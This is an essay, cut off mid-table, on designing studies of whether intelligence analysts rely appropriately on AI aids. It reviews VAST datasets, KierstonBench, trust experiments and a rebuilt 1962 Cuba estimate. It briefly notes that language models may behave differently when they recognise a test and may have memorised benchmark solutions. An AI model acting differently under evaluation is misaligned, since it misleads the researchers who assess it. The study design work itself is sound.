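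The project supplied datasets for the VAST contest, later the VAST Challenge, a competition for software that helps people explore data. *Evaluating Visual Analytics at the 2007 VAST Symposium Contest* (Plaisant, Grinstein and colleagues, 2008) describes a set with 1,500 news stories, two blog excerpts, ten pictures and three small databases. Analysts wrote the scenarios, and the set contained deliberate gaps. Contestants had about four months to identify the people involved, date the events and write a summary, and they needed no outside knowledge.

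The judges' key included a timeline for each plot and pointers to the documents that held the evidence. In a reliance study, a researcher could use those pointers to check whether an analyst who rejected wrong advice had opened the reports that refuted it or had simply guessed.

Contestants gained points for naming plotters and correctly identifying bystanders, and lost half a point for each person they wrongly accused or missed. A study of over-reliance would need to rethink this scoring, and might reasonably penalise a false accusation more heavily.

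The contest also showed how an aid can fail without giving wrong advice. Georgia Tech's team at first found few connections between documents because some key names in the supplied data were tagged in only some of the places they appeared. Filling in the missing tags added more than 6,000 links between names and documents. An analyst who relied on the software before that correction could easily have concluded that two people had no connection.

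Later sets used other kinds of evidence. PNNL's *IEEE VAST 2009 Challenge* gave contestants badge and network records, social network data and video, and asked them to find an embassy employee who was leaking information to a criminal organisation.

Researchers have also adapted VAST sets for experiments. *Talk to the Wall* (2024) used a version of a 2006 weapon-smuggling plot, in which ten of the 61 text files were news articles about the plot. *Guided By AI* (2024) is closer to reliance research because it studied trust in AI guidance, using 1,023,077 invented social-media messages from the 2011 set. Members of the public tagged messages about illness during an epidemic, a task the researchers chose partly because it required no expertise. The study is therefore a weak test of whether experts know when to overrule an aid.

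Old VAST sets have another drawback for studies of language-model aids, which may have been trained on the solutions. The SEMVAST Project keeps the sets in a public repository. Human contestants also benefited from published solutions, and Plaisant and colleagues report much better analyses in 2007, after teams could practise on the 2006 task and its answer. To check whether an aid already has the solution, a researcher can ask it the question without giving it the documents. If it still identifies the culprit, the case is unusable, and changing the names may not be enough to make it usable.

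### Generating new cases with language models

Language models make it easier to write new cases. In May 2026, Cisco Talos, a security research group, introduced EvidenceForge, an open-source tool that generates computer logs for training security analysts and testing detection software. The user works with a language model to develop the attack story, and an ordinary program then writes the logs in more than 20 formats.

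Cisco Talos uses a program for this second job because a language model would struggle to keep thousands of cross-referenced values consistent. The program generates every log from a single record of each event, so a login has the same time in every log that records it. It also adds harmless events that look suspicious, and leaves gaps where no sensor in the invented network could have recorded anything. The output includes a briefing for analysts that reveals nothing about the attack, and a separate file with the answer.

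Microsoft's *Accelerating detection engineering using AI assisted synthetic attack logs generation* (2026) describes how AI can translate accounts of attackers' behaviour directly into logs. The EvidenceForge approach is safer for a reliance study, because one wrong timestamp could give the culprit an alibi and make the answer key wrong.

Intelligence reports are mostly prose, which a simple program can't write well. A researcher can have a language model write them and still keep the writing separate from inventing the scenario, by giving the model only the facts for one report at a time. A model given the ending may hint at it in earlier reports. Someone must then check every name, date and place in the text against the list of traces.

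*LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) tested language models on three older plots used in training and analysis competitions: Sign of the Crescent, Atlantic Storm and Manpad. For the first two, the researchers separated facts stated in the reports from conclusions that a reader must infer. They argue that only the inferred conclusions test a model's analytical ability. The same distinction is useful in an answer key for a reliance study. An analyst can check a stated fact against the reports in seconds, so advice about such facts is a poor test of when to defer.

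Semenov and Dorofeev's KierstonBench is a recent example with records like those available to police and intelligence analysts. Their software simulates a day in the lives of about 125,000 residents of Allentown, Pennsylvania, then derives phone, bank, government and plate-reader records from what each resident did. To stage an incident, the researchers change the movements of the people involved and regenerate the affected records. In a case about shots fired on a street corner, they also designate another armed resident nearby, if there is one, as a decoy.

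Sixteen language models each attempted 32 tasks once. Most could link a phone or a number plate to its owner, but none identified the perpetrator in any of the five tasks that asked for one. In the street-corner case, ten models named the wrong person and six declined to answer. Among the models whose work the researchers examined, several treated gun ownership or a criminal record as evidence of guilt.

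Errors like these would be valuable in a reliance study because they come with plausible reasons. KierstonBench tests models working alone, so a researcher would have to add the analysts. Because Semenov and Dorofeev have released the software but not the tasks, a researcher can generate cases that no model has seen.

### Trust and performance in simulated tasks

In *The Role of Trust and Automation*, Hoye, Caylor and colleagues (2018) report an experiment that combined people, an automated aid and simulated intelligence tasks. They randomly assigned 458 participants to one of three schemes for annotating text. Each participant then completed three tasks with guidance from the aid.

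Participants who trusted the aid more performed better across task types. Hoye and colleagues found no significant interaction between trust and annotation scheme, so they could not show that trust was more strongly linked to performance under one scheme than another.

The link between trust and performance has more than one possible explanation. If the aid was usually right, participants could have done well by complying with it, and skilled participants may have trusted it because it often agreed with them. The researchers randomly assigned the annotation schemes but not trust, so the result does not show that raising trust would improve performance. It also does not show whether participants who trusted the aid rejected its mistakes. Repeating the experiment and recording participants' first answers could test that.

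### Probability tasks with a calculated answer

Suppose the armed group in the border case attacks in 20 percent of months. Trucks gather near the border in 60 percent of months with an attack and 15 percent of months without one. The group's radios go silent in 50 percent of months with an attack and 25 percent of the others. This month both signs appear. Bayes' rule gives the odds of an attack:

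(0.20 ÷ 0.80) × (0.60 ÷ 0.15) × (0.50 ÷ 0.25) = 0.25 × 4 × 2 = 2

Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of 67 percent. This calculation assumes that the two signs are unrelated, both in months with an attack and in months without one. If the radios usually go silent whenever trucks gather, the silence adds little and the answer could be close to 50 percent. The instructions therefore need to state this assumption.

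Now suppose the aid makes the common mistake of ignoring how rare attacks are. It gets odds of 4 × 2 = 8, or 89 percent. After seeing this, one analyst moves from 40 percent to 65, and another moves from 60 to 80. Both have moved towards a wrong estimate, but the first is now much closer to the correct 67 percent, while the second is further from it. The ideal weight of advice was just over a half for the first analyst and just under a quarter for the second.

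The researcher can also calculate each estimate's expected Brier score. If *q* is the correct probability and *f* is the analyst's estimate, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*f* − *q*)². An analyst who moves from 40 to 65 percent improves the expected score from 0.29 to 0.22, and one who moves from 60 to 80 percent worsens it from 0.23 to 0.24. These expected scores do not depend on whether the group attacked.

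Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave a harder version of this task to 50 UK intelligence analysts, without an AI aid. The analysts read about a person from an invented region and estimated the chance that they belonged to each of four tribes. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population (5, 20, 30 and 45 percent) and how common 12 traits were in each tribe. Bayes' rule gave answers of 8, 15, 46 and 31 percent.

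Half the analysts had just been trained in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) and had to use it, while the other half worked as they liked. In ACH, analysts rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis and favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Estimates were off by an average of 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without it, compared with 33 for random numbers. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

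The analysts' four probabilities should have added up to 100 percent. On average they added up to 177 percent with ACH and 154 percent without it. When the researchers adjusted each analyst's figures to total 100, the average error across both groups fell from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9.

If a researcher adds an aid to the task, an analyst whose estimates total 154 percent will probably lower some of them after seeing four from the aid that total 100, whatever the quality of the advice. Weight of advice would count that correction as reliance. The researcher can avoid this by asking about only one hypothesis, or by asking analysts to make their estimates total 100 before they see the advice.

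Analysts who used ACH were much better at rating which traits were informative. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a standard measure of usefulness, against 0.17 in the other group. Yet their probability estimates were no more accurate. An aid that explains its reasoning might similarly help analysts see which evidence matters without helping them notice that the aid's estimate is wrong. A study should therefore score both analysts' estimates and their reasons for them.

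Even a calculated answer depends on choices that others could dispute. Mandel and colleagues assumed that the traits were independent within each tribe, and acknowledge that the task did not require this. Two of the traits, employment and a reasonably high socio-economic status, often go together. Dhami et al. (2019) also note that ACH departs from Bayes' rule when some hypotheses start out much more likely than others. An analyst who correctly applied an approved method could therefore score badly, so the instructions should specify the standard for scoring answers.

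Probability tasks also give analysts all the evidence that the aid has, so they test whether an analyst can recognise a bad calculation. To test how analysts respond to an aid that has more evidence than they do, the researcher can give the aid an extra sign and calculate the answer key from the combined evidence.

### Validity costs and how to reduce them

People solving an invented case usually assume that it has a solution, but real analysts often search for a plot and find nothing. If participants know that one of three firms must be guilty and can't tell which, they have good reason to accept whatever name the aid suggests. A researcher can include cases with no plot, and cases in which the reports are inconclusive, without telling participants how many there are.

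KierstonBench includes unsettled cases and lets models decline to answer. Fully identifying the right person scores 1 point, fully identifying the wrong one loses 1, and declining scores 0. Naming a single suspect therefore scores better on average than declining only if the chance of being right is above 50 percent. In a reliance study, the correct answer for an unsettled case should be "cannot tell". Accepting a named suspect would then count as over-reliance even if that person is guilty in the hidden plot.

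Invented evidence is also more relevant and reliable than real reporting. In Sign of the Crescent, 25 of the 41 reports are relevant, and in Atlantic Storm, 65 of 111 are. The person in the tribes experiment had taken a truth serum, so that analysts would not worry about lies. Analysts can then more easily notice that the evidence contradicts the aid, so researchers may find less over-reliance than an agency would. Researchers can add more background material unrelated to the plot and introduce errors at realistic rates. For example, the simulated plate readers in KierstonBench misread 2 percent of plates by day and 4.5 percent at twilight.

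Deception is harder to imitate. Plaisant and colleagues left it as a possible addition to future VAST sets. KierstonBench has three cases with a false witness, and in one of them, a hoax call about an armed intruder, 15 of the 16 models correctly identified the caller as responsible. But that caller told one story and never changed it, whereas a foreign intelligence service can find out what analysts believe and plant more evidence accordingly. A researcher can ask someone to play the adversary by reading the pilot participants' reasoning and writing false reports to mislead people who reason that way. Some of these reports should be designed to fool the aid but not a careful analyst. The person writing them will still have far less time and knowledge than a real service.

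The models in the hoax case had to answer the question "Who is behind this incident?", which may have suggested that the call was false. People in experiments also look for such hints, and they may reject advice only because they assume a study of AI advice must include some that is wrong. Semenov and Dorofeev removed scoring rules and simulation terms from the instructions because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Analysts will know they are in a study, and Cisco Talos concedes that purely synthetic data will not always fool an experienced analyst. The researcher can make most cases routine and word all the questions neutrally. At the end, before explaining the purpose, the researcher should ask participants what they thought the study was testing and check whether those who guessed correctly behaved differently.

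Authors also build their own theories into a case. In KierstonBench's school shooting, the culprit was a student who died at the scene, while two of the models favoured armed adults who had left. If the author had made one of those adults the culprit, the same reasoning would have looked impressive. An author who believes analysts are good at catching an aid's mistakes may put an obvious contradiction beside each mistake. Researchers can use several authors and choose the culprit at random before anyone writes the traces. Someone who does not know what the study is meant to show should choose the aid's errors, though how often it errs is a separate decision. Researchers also need many cases, because 200 analysts working on one case give a precise answer about that case only.

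Finally, an aid may perform better on machine-written reports than on real ones. Language models tend to keep names consistent and spell out connections that a hurried human source would leave unclear. In computer security, invented background activity has made intrusion detectors look much better at dismissing harmless events than they are. In a reliance study, the aid would be more accurate than it is in real use, so following it would look wiser than it is.

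One precaution is to produce the plot and the background in the same way. *Performance Evaluation for Automated Threat Detection* describes a counter-terrorism test set in which most of the evidence came from harmless activity modelled in a similar way to the threats. A researcher can also train a simple classifier on features such as sentence length. If the classifier can pick out the plot reports, the aid may also be able to do so without understanding them. Different models should write the reports and give the advice. People can also write some of the reports from the same traces, so that the researcher can compare the aid's accuracy on the two versions. If the aid gets 90 percent right with the machine-written reports and 75 percent with the human ones, the study should use the human ones. A further check is to run the aid on real past cases.

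## Varying the aid's accuracy to see whether reliance follows

A researcher can prepare two versions of an aid, one more accurate than the other, and randomly assign each analyst to one of them. If analysts rely on the aid appropriately, those with the more accurate version should follow it more often when it disagrees with them. Random assignment makes it unlikely that a large difference in how often the two groups follow the aid comes from differences between the analysts.

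This comparison requires only each version's overall accuracy, so a researcher could measure both versions on resolved questions and then watch analysts use them on questions that may never resolve. This works only if the versions are about as accurate on the new questions as on the old ones. Most experimenters avoid relying on that assumption by using tasks with known answers, such as invented scenarios, and choosing which advice will be wrong.

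Analysts should follow the better version of the aid more often. How much more depends on how often each version is right when it disagrees with them. The earlier formula for this rate requires the share of cases in which the analyst and the aid disagree, but if their errors are independent, their accuracies are enough to calculate it.

### How often an aid is right when it disagrees

Suppose an analyst answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy *h* and an aid answers them with accuracy *a*. Their errors are independent, so the aid is no more likely to be wrong when the analyst is wrong. They disagree when exactly one of them is right:

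- The aid is right and the analyst is wrong in a share *a*(1 − *h*) of all cases.
- The analyst is right and the aid is wrong in a share *h*(1 − *a*).

The aid is therefore right in this share of disagreements:

*a*(1 − *h*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

When an analyst who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees with an aid that has 60 percent accuracy, the aid is right 39 percent of the time (0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.28)). With 90 percent accuracy, the aid is right in 79 percent of disagreements (0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07)). An analyst who can't tell good advice from bad should therefore always reject the weaker aid's advice in a disagreement and always follow the stronger aid's.

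Suppose an experiment finds that analysts follow the weaker aid in 55 percent of disagreements and the stronger one in 65 percent. This difference is far too small, but with enough participants it would be statistically significant, and a researcher might conclude that reliance follows accuracy. If the analysts choose blindly which advice to follow, they are right in 49 percent of disagreements with the weaker aid, when they could have been right in 61 percent by always keeping their own answers. With the stronger aid they are right in 59 percent, when they could have been right in 79 percent by always following it.

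At these rates of reliance, analysts will make errors however well they judge individual cases. The weaker aid is right in only 39 of every 100 disagreements, so analysts who follow it in 55 must accept wrong advice at least 16 times. The stronger aid is right in 79, so analysts who follow it in 65 must reject correct advice at least 14 times.

The right response also depends on the analyst's skill. An analyst who is right 95 percent of the time should usually reject even the stronger aid, which would be right in only 32 percent of their disagreements. For an analyst who is right 70 percent of the time, aids with 75 and 90 percent accuracy are both worth following, since they would be right in 56 and 79 percent of disagreements. Such analysts may therefore be relying on the aids appropriately even if they follow both equally often. For a clear test, a researcher should choose one aid that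 is less accurate than the analysts and one that is more accurate.

Errors are rarely independent in practice, because the same misleading report can lead both the analyst and the aid to the wrong answer. The table shows how often the aid is right when it disagrees with an analyst who is 70 percent accurate.

| Aid's overall accuracy | Errors never coincide | Errors are independent | Errors coincide as often as possible |
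|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 30% | 0% |
| 60% | 43% | 39% | 0% |
| 80% | 60% | 63% | 100% |
| 90% | 75% | 79% | 100% |

As the analyst and the aid share more errors, they disagree less often and their disagreements become more one-sided. Whichever is more accurate overall is still right in most disagreements, so the overlap changes how strongly analysts should respond but not which aid they should prefer. Shared errors also hide some failures, because a planted report that fools both produces no disagreement.

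### Choosing how the accuracy varies

A researcher can give each analyst one aid or both. One aid per analyst is closer to normal work, but differences in skill and caution between analysts make the result less precise. Analysts who use both aids serve as their own comparison, but they may guess that the study is about the difference and exaggerate their response to it. A bad experience with the weaker aid can also make them wary of the stronger one. Half of these analysts should therefore start with the weaker aid and half with the stronger, and the researcher should check whether the order affected the results.

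The researcher must also decide how analysts learn the aid's accuracy. Stating a figure is quick, gives everyone the same information, and tests whether analysts can use it. Letting analysts learn from feedback tests whether they can work out the accuracy for themselves, but requires cases with known answers. If the researcher does both, the stated figure has to be true, or analysts will soon see from the feedback that it is wrong.

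Most study designs keep an aid's accuracy constant. Lowering it partway through a study tests whether analysts notice that the aid has become less accurate, as might happen when an armed group changes its methods.

It also matters where the errors fall. Two aids might each be right in 80 of 100 cases, but one makes errors at random while the other is right in 76 of 80 routine cases and only 4 of 20 cases involving deception. If the analyst is right 70 percent of the time in both kinds of case, and the analyst's errors are otherwise independent of the aid's, each aid disagrees with the analyst in about 38 cases and is right in 24 of them.

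When the aid's errors are random, the analyst has no pattern to find and can do no better than follow the aid every time, which gives the right answer in 63 percent of disagreements. When the errors are concentrated, an analyst who follows the aid in routine cases and rejects it when deception is likely will be right in 89 percent. An experimenter can therefore use random errors to test whether analysts follow the aid at a suitable rate, and concentrated errors to test whether they know when to follow it. Agencies usually want to know the second.

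### An experiment with West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians. The cadets, students on a compulsory international relations course, took part in May 2025. The civilians came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. To match the cadets, the researchers kept only respondents aged 25 or under who had attended university.

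Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features obscured. In most rounds they gave a first answer, saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and then gave a final answer. In the rest, they received no recommendation.

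Each recommendation came with a label that described its source either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as "still undergoing testing". The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was correct, independently of the label.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the label described a well-tested source and 4.6 percent when it did not. Civilians did so in 11.7 and 11.4 percent, a difference chance could easily explain. Neither group responded measurably to whether the source was an AI or a human. Overall switching is about twice as high in the paper's summary tables, at 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for civilians, so the contrast between labels is more informative than the exact rates.

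Kahn and colleagues measured over-reliance using only the five easier rounds. In harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden, so participants could not check the advice by eye. Excluding those rounds is defensible, because accepting wrong advice that nobody could have checked is not clearly a mistake, but they are the rounds that most resemble intelligence work.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
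|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switches to wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Switches to wrong advice ÷ all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Modelled rate when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The two sets of percentages have different denominators. The raw figures, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, are percentages of all easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was correct and following it could not be an error. The modelled figures come from a regression on 870 rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. About half the advice should have been wrong, so halving the raw denominators gives 7.8 and 18.0 percent, very close to the modelled rates.

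Even the modelled figures understate how often participants over-relied on the aid when it disagreed with them. A participant who had already made the same mistake as the aid could not switch to it, but the round still counts in the denominator. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and civilians 52 percent. If they did about as well in the easier rounds, cadets switched to wrong advice in roughly 10 percent of the cases where it contradicted them, and civilians in roughly 35 percent.

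The paper also reports "algorithm aversion", its name for under-reliance, in 44.4 percent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 percent of the civilians'. It concludes that both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice, but the counts do not support this. Cadets received correct advice in about 258 rounds, and in most of those their first answer was probably already correct. The paper counts 229 rejections, which appear to include rounds in which cadets agreed with the advice from the start and so had no reason to switch.

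Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' lower over-reliance, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The groups also differed in nationality, sex and the year of the survey. The difference in skill may matter most. If advice is randomly right half the time, it is right in only 23 percent of disagreements with someone who is 77 percent accurate, but in 48 percent of disagreements with someone who is 52 percent accurate. Cadets therefore had good reason to keep their answers, while the average civilian lost almost no accuracy by switching. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

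### When the stated accuracy is not the real accuracy

Kahn and colleagues describe the cadets as better calibrated than the civilians, partly because the cadets responded to the label. Calibrated reliance normally means reliance that matches an aid's accuracy, but in this experiment advice from the "well-tested" source was as likely to be wrong as advice from the other source.

The cadets were sensible to give more weight to a well-tested source, given the information they had. But this did not improve their scores against the correct answers, and a cadet with 77 percent accuracy would have done best by ignoring both sources. The experiment is good evidence that cadets use information about testing, but it cannot show whether their reliance follows accuracy, because the two sources were equally accurate.

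A reliability label can test calibration only if it is true. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* described an aid with 90 percent reliability as "highly reliable" and one with 65 percent as "only reasonably reliable", without giving participants the figures. This makes the right response hard to define, because two careful people could reasonably disagree about what "highly reliable" means.

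Stated error rates help only if they cover the errors that matter. In *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) recruited 400 people online and analysed responses from 390. Participants judged whether pictures of faces were real or AI-generated, with advice from two supposed detection systems on 32 images each. The researchers told them that one system wrongly flagged 3 percent of real images as fake and the other 30 percent. Neither system existed, and the advice attributed to each was wrong on half the images. Half the participants had first read about harm caused by such fakes.

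People who had not read those accounts accepted 59 percent of "fake" verdicts from the 3-percent system and 53 percent from the 30-percent system. But they accepted 67 percent of "real" verdicts from the 3-percent system and 74 percent from the 30-percent system. Each system gave both verdicts equally often, so overall acceptance was about 63 percent for both. A researcher who reported only the overall rate would have concluded that the stated error rate had no effect.

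People who had read about the harm accepted "fake" verdicts from the 30-percent system more often (63 percent against 57). Zhou and colleagues suggest that these participants preferred false alarms to missed fakes. But reading about the harm did not measurably change how risky participants considered deepfakes at the end, so this explanation is uncertain.

Participants could not tell from the stated error rate alone how far to believe a "real" verdict, because that also depends on how many fakes a system misses. If both systems had missed 20 percent of fakes, and half the images had been fake, a "real" verdict would have been right 83 percent of the time from the 3-percent system and 78 percent from the 30-percent system. Participants should then have believed the 30-percent system's "real" verdicts slightly less. Zhou and colleagues think people may have assumed that a system with many false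 alarms would miss few fakes.

An aid that warns of attacks raises the same problem. A researcher should state its false-alarm rate and its miss rate, and report separately how often analysts follow its "attack" and "no attack" predictions. Recording first answers, which Zhou and colleagues did not do, would also help.

### Advice that is no better than chance

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested people with a robot whose advice was random. In each of 12 rounds of a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed with half their answers and disagreed with the other half, regardless of whether the answers were correct. Participants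 received no feedback on accuracy.

In the first experiment, the 135 participants reversed their answers in 58.3 percent of disagreements with the robot. In the second, the 423 online participants did so in 67.3 percent. Their first answers had been right 72.1 percent of the time in the first experiment and 65.0 percent in the second, so the robot was right in only about 28 and 35 percent of disagreements.

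Participants in the first experiment had some sense of which answers to reverse. When the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent, but random reversals would have lowered it to about 46 percent. The figures imply that they reversed about 53 percent of their correct answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones. The second experiment's figures are harder to interpret. Accuracy fell to 41.3 percent, below the 45 percent that random reversals would give, although the paper reports that participants were less likely to reverse correct answers.

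Participants had little chance of discovering that the robot was guessing. A robot with 90 percent accuracy would have disagreed with the people in the first experiment in about 4 of the 12 rounds, while the random one disagreed in 6. Participants also tended to rate the robot as intelligent, although it had warned them that it could be wrong. Holbrook and colleagues showed that people often followed bad advice, but without a more accurate robot for comparison, they could not show whether people would have followed good advice more.

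### Learning an aid's accuracy from feedback

Many experimenters tell participants the correct answer after each decision. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, such studies have found that people put more trust in more accurate machines.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this depends on feedback. Participants answered two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

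With feedback after each conversation, helpful assistants persuaded people 67 percent of the time and consistently wrong ones 21 percent. Without feedback, the rates were 38 percent for helpful assistants and 48 percent for wrong ones, and Jones and colleagues describe the two kinds of assistant as equally persuasive.

Feedback did not fully protect people either. In the first experiment, with 123 students, an assistant that had just been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61 percent of participants on the last question, compared with 95 percent for one that had always been right. The researchers had picked a question on which each student felt unsure, so these rates are probably higher than they would be for an analyst with a firm view.

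The design also removed a clue to accuracy that people would ordinarily have, because every assistant agreed with the participant on two of the first four questions, regardless of its accuracy. In practice, a more accurate aid usually agrees more often with a competent analyst. If their errors were independent, an analyst who is 70 percent accurate would disagree with a 60 percent accurate aid in 46 percent of cases and with a 90 percent accurate aid in 34 percent. People without feedback might therefore learn somewhat more about a real aid's accuracy than they did in this experiment.

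In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), researchers varied advisers' accuracy separately from how often they agreed with participants. Without feedback, participants' stated trust depended on how often advisers agreed with them, not on how accurate the advisers were. An aid trained on an agency's past reports could therefore repeat its analysts' mistakes and earn their trust by often agreeing with them.

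People can be slow to learn how accurate an aid is, even with immediate feedback. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed data from 240 students who classified ships with an automated aid. The students saw the correct answer after each of 120 or 160 decisions and estimated the chance that the aid would be right next time. In most conditions, the aid's accuracy changed without warning. The students' estimates moved towards the true accuracy but lagged behind it, and the most recent result affected them strongly.

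The learning model that best fitted the data overall updates the estimate after each decision:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (latest result − old estimate)

The model codes the latest result as 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. It normally uses a slow learning rate and switches to a fast one after a big surprise. In the first of the three experiments, the slow rate averaged 0.03. If an aid's accuracy fell from 90 to 60 percent, someone learning at that rate would need about 23 results to adjust halfway. Some students did not seem to learn at all. Among those whose data clearly favoured one model, a model with no learning fitted best for 7 to 47 percent, depending on the condition.

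Measuring trust instead of reliance could make learning harder to detect. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, participants' trust depended on the aid's initial accuracy but did not follow later changes in accuracy, even with immediate feedback.

### When feedback is late or missing

An analyst who learns the truth about two cases a month would take almost a year to collect 23 results, and the developer may have replaced the aid by then. A handful of results can also be misleading. An aid that is right 60 percent of the time has about a one in three chance of getting at least four of its first five cases right, and many analysts would reasonably conclude from that record that the aid was very good.

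The cases that resolve may also give a distorted picture of the aid's accuracy. If an agency inspects only the sites that the aid flags, analysts will learn of its false alarms but not of the weapons sites it missed. They may come to doubt its warnings but keep trusting it when it flags nothing, which could be the more dangerous error.

When analysts use several aids, they also have to work out which one caused a bad result. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this in a naval battle game. Players divided five aircraft between attack and defence, making a decision each minute for up to seven minutes. One AI adviser recommended how many to use for defence and another how many to use for attack. Players saw a running score and a final result, but neither showed which decisions had helped or hurt them.

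The researchers analysed six games from each of 26 players. Scores depended mainly on the timing of the defence, and players did best when they sent defenders late and gradually. The defence adviser tended to recommend sending them immediately and in groups. Yet after bad games, players often kept their defensive strategy and delayed their attacks instead, which made less difference to the score. Parakh and Feigh interpret this as players blaming the wrong decisions and the wrong adviser.

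The evidence for misplaced blame is suggestive at best. The researchers inferred blame from players' moves and did not analyse the questionnaires in which players described the advisers' mistakes. A player who delays an attack may simply want to keep aircraft in reserve. The "best" strategy was only the one that scored highest in these games. Players who departed from the advice also went on to face different situations and receive different advice.

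The experiment varied the advisers' competence, but it can't show whether players' reliance changed with it. Players had well-trained advisers in the medium and hard games and poorly trained ones in the easy games. If they followed the poorly trained advisers less, that could be because they needed less help. A study of accuracy should give each version of the aid to some analysts at every level of difficulty.

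Agencies can make blame easier to assign by saving each aid's output when the analyst makes the judgment. Suppose a translation tool misreads an intercepted order and a forecasting assistant then predicts an attack that never comes. Without the saved translation, an analyst reviewing the case six months later would probably blame the forecasting assistant.

Researchers can let participants learn how accurate an aid is before measuring how much they rely on it. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022), participants predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again, with advice from a computer program. They received feedback after every question in the first part and none in the second. In an intelligence study, analysts could practise on resolved cases with either a more accurate or a less accurate aid, then use the same aid on open cases. If analysts with the more accurate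 aid do not follow it more on the open cases, either they did not learn how accurate it was or they did not act on what they learned. Asking them, between the two parts, to estimate the aid's accuracy would help show which.

Analysts in such a study would get much better feedback than most get at work. The researcher could therefore tell some analysts only the aid's true accuracy on similar cases, and give others neither practice nor an accuracy figure. If analysts who are told the accuracy adjust their reliance as well as those who practised, an agency could publish test results for its aids instead of waiting for analysts to learn from experience.

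## Using past cases whose outcomes are known

Archives hold many questions that once divided analysts and have since been answered. A researcher can take such a question, remove every document that arrived after a chosen date, and ask today's analysts to answer it with an aid. Past cases come with real evidence, including errors, gaps and lies that are hard to imitate in an invented scenario. But the analysts or the researcher may already know the outcome, or the aid may contain information about it.

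The work runs in this order:

1. Choose a declassified case whose outcome later evidence settled.
2. Fix a cut-off date, the file date. A report written before it that reached headquarters after it stays out.
3. Rebuild the file as it stood on that date, including the reports that turned out to be wrong or irrelevant.
4. Disguise names, places and dates.
5. Write the question from what officials were asking at the time.
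6. Set the answer key from later evidence, and record separately what the file supported.
7. Once participants have given their final answers, test whether they recognised the case.

### The September 1962 estimate on Cuba

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union sharply increased its arms deliveries to Cuba. On 19 September the US Intelligence Board, which spoke for all the agencies, approved an estimate of what this meant, CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962). The agencies concluded that the Soviets mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They thought the Soviets might be tempted to add light bombers, submarines or more short-range missiles. They also thought medium-range or intermediate-range missiles would bring a considerable military advantage, but that sending them would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". On 14 October a US spy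 plane photographed sites for these longer-range missiles in Cuba.

Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimate, admitted in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that it "came down on the wrong side" but defended the reasoning. By 19 September the agencies had no information that the Soviets had decided to send missiles. Human observers supplied more than a thousand pieces of information in the six months to 14 October, and the CIA's inspector general later linked eight of them to offensive weapons. Kent thought that two or three of the eight should have made analysts stop and reconsider, but none of those arrived before the board finished. Aerial photographs had repeatedly proved ground observers wrong. Without direct evidence, the board relied on the Soviet leaders' record of caution.

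These proportions matter when a researcher rebuilds the file. A faithful sample of 200 reports, with a file date of 14 October, would include one or two of the eight. A file with all eight and thirty others would make the missiles easy to spot. Historians' collections are a poor substitute for the original traffic because their editors chose documents with the outcome in mind.

The file should also include the suspicions people already had. State Department's *September 1962*, a list of that month's documents, has an entry for a cable of 16 September about possible medium-range missiles. John McCone, the CIA's director, objected to the estimate on 20 September, a day too late for the file but in time to help with the key. McCone argued in State Department's *Telegram 25591 to McCone, September 20* that a Cuban base would give the Soviets a strong bargaining position elsewhere, so they "might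 take an unexpected risk". (The heading appears to reverse the sender and the recipient, which is a reason to check such labels before using them to rebuild a file.)

### One case, two answer keys

Suppose a researcher gives analysts the file of 19 September and asks whether the Soviet Union will place medium-range missiles in Cuba by the end of the year. It did, but if Kent was right about the evidence, the best judgment from that file was that this was unlikely. Every cell of the reliance table then depends on whether the researcher scores answers against the outcome or against that judgment.

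| Analyst's response to the aid | Key is the outcome | Key is the best judgment on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Follows an aid that says "unlikely" | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |
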